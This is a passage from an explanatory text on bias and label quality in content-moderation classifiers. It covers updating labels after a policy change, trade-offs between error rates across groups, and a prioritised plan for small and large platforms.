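Policy changes make old labels wrong even if they were right at the time. Lu and colleagues studied this with 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts, 10,000 of which received different labels under a revised policy. Like the case-based system in the section on retraining, theirs classifies each post by a vote among similar earlier cases, using up to 16 from a library of 40,000. Staff apply the new policy by updating the library's labels, without retraining the model.

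The library system's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9% after the policy change, and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned language model fell from about 77% to 65% on both measures. The library system did well partly because expert moderators had supplied the revised labels. If the policy change affected the same share of the library as of the whole dataset, the moderators would have had to relabel about 8,000 of the library's cases, and they might have had to check many more to find them.

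Lu and colleagues also warn against storing many nearly identical cases. If the 16 closest posts include nine mislabelled copies of a harmless joke, those copies will outvote seven correct cases. Mass reporting could create this imbalance, so the platform should remove near-duplicates before relabelling. Even a well-balanced library will keep the moderators' biases if the same people relabel it in the same way.

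### When reducing one error increases another

A platform can reduce false positives for a group by raising the removal threshold for that group's posts, but it will probably miss more of the group's violations. Suppose group B publishes 1,000 permitted posts and 100 violations. At the current threshold, the classifier removes 100 of the permitted posts and misses 20 of the violations. A higher threshold might reduce the wrongful removals to 50 but increase the missed violations to 35.

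Whether this helps B depends partly on whom the extra 15 posts attack. If most target B's own members, the group gains freedom to speak but loses protection from abuse. The platform should therefore break down missed violations by the group targeted as well as by the author's group. A more accurate classifier could reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

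Some fairness measures also conflict because groups break a rule at different rates. Suppose two groups each publish 1,000 posts, with 100 violations in group A and 200 in group B. The classifier catches 80% of violations and wrongly removes 5% of permitted posts in both groups.

| Group | Violations removed | Permitted posts removed | Share of removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 45 | 36% |
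| B | 160 | 40 | 20% |

The error rates are equal, but a removal in group A is much more likely to be wrong than one in group B. To reduce the share of A's removals that are mistaken to 20% while still catching 80 violations, the classifier could wrongly remove only 20 of A's permitted posts, a false positive rate of 2.2% compared with 5% for B. The platform has to decide which inequality matters more for each rule, and it should do so before comparing remedies.

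Remedies can also interfere with each other. If reviewers label five permitted posts as violations in a random 1% sample, weighting each label by 100 makes those five errors count as 500 violations. A second reviewer, preferably someone who understands the dialect, should therefore check the violation labels with the largest weights.

### Where to start

A small platform with 10,000 posts and 120 reviews a day could proceed in this order:

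1. **Stop creating false labels.** Engineers leave unreviewed posts unlabelled instead of storing them as permitted, and don't treat automatic removals as confirmed violations. This requires no extra reviews.
2. **Record where each label came from.** The record should include why the post went to review, its chance of selection, and whether the reviewer saw a score.
3. **Set aside 12 reviews a day for a lottery, with scores hidden.** This produces 4,380 labels a year, including about 44 violations if 1% of posts break the rules. Each post has only about a 0.12% chance of selection, so its weight would be over 800. These labels are more useful for spotting large problems than for weighted training.
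4. **Correct labels after successful appeals.** Staff also check some removals that nobody appealed.
5. **Try a policy-based model on the clearest rules.** Jury-style models and adversarial training can wait, because a small platform is unlikely to have enough labels for each group.

A large platform has the resources to find out which fault causes most of the bias before it chooses a remedy. It should start by drawing a random sample of posts from every language and score range, and have people who understand the relevant dialect label some of them. If their labels differ from those of the usual reviewers, the platform should improve its instructions and reviewer pool and relabel the affected data. If the labels agree but reviewers rarely see certain kinds of post, it should give those posts a larger chance of review and weight the results accordingly. If hiding the classifier's scores changes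 reviewers' decisions, it should keep collecting some labels from reviewers who can't see the scores.

The platform should retrain one copy of the classifier with the remedy and one without it, and compare them over several rounds. If the remedy reduces wrongful removals of a group's posts but leaves more abuse of that group online, engineers should change it before using it across the platform.
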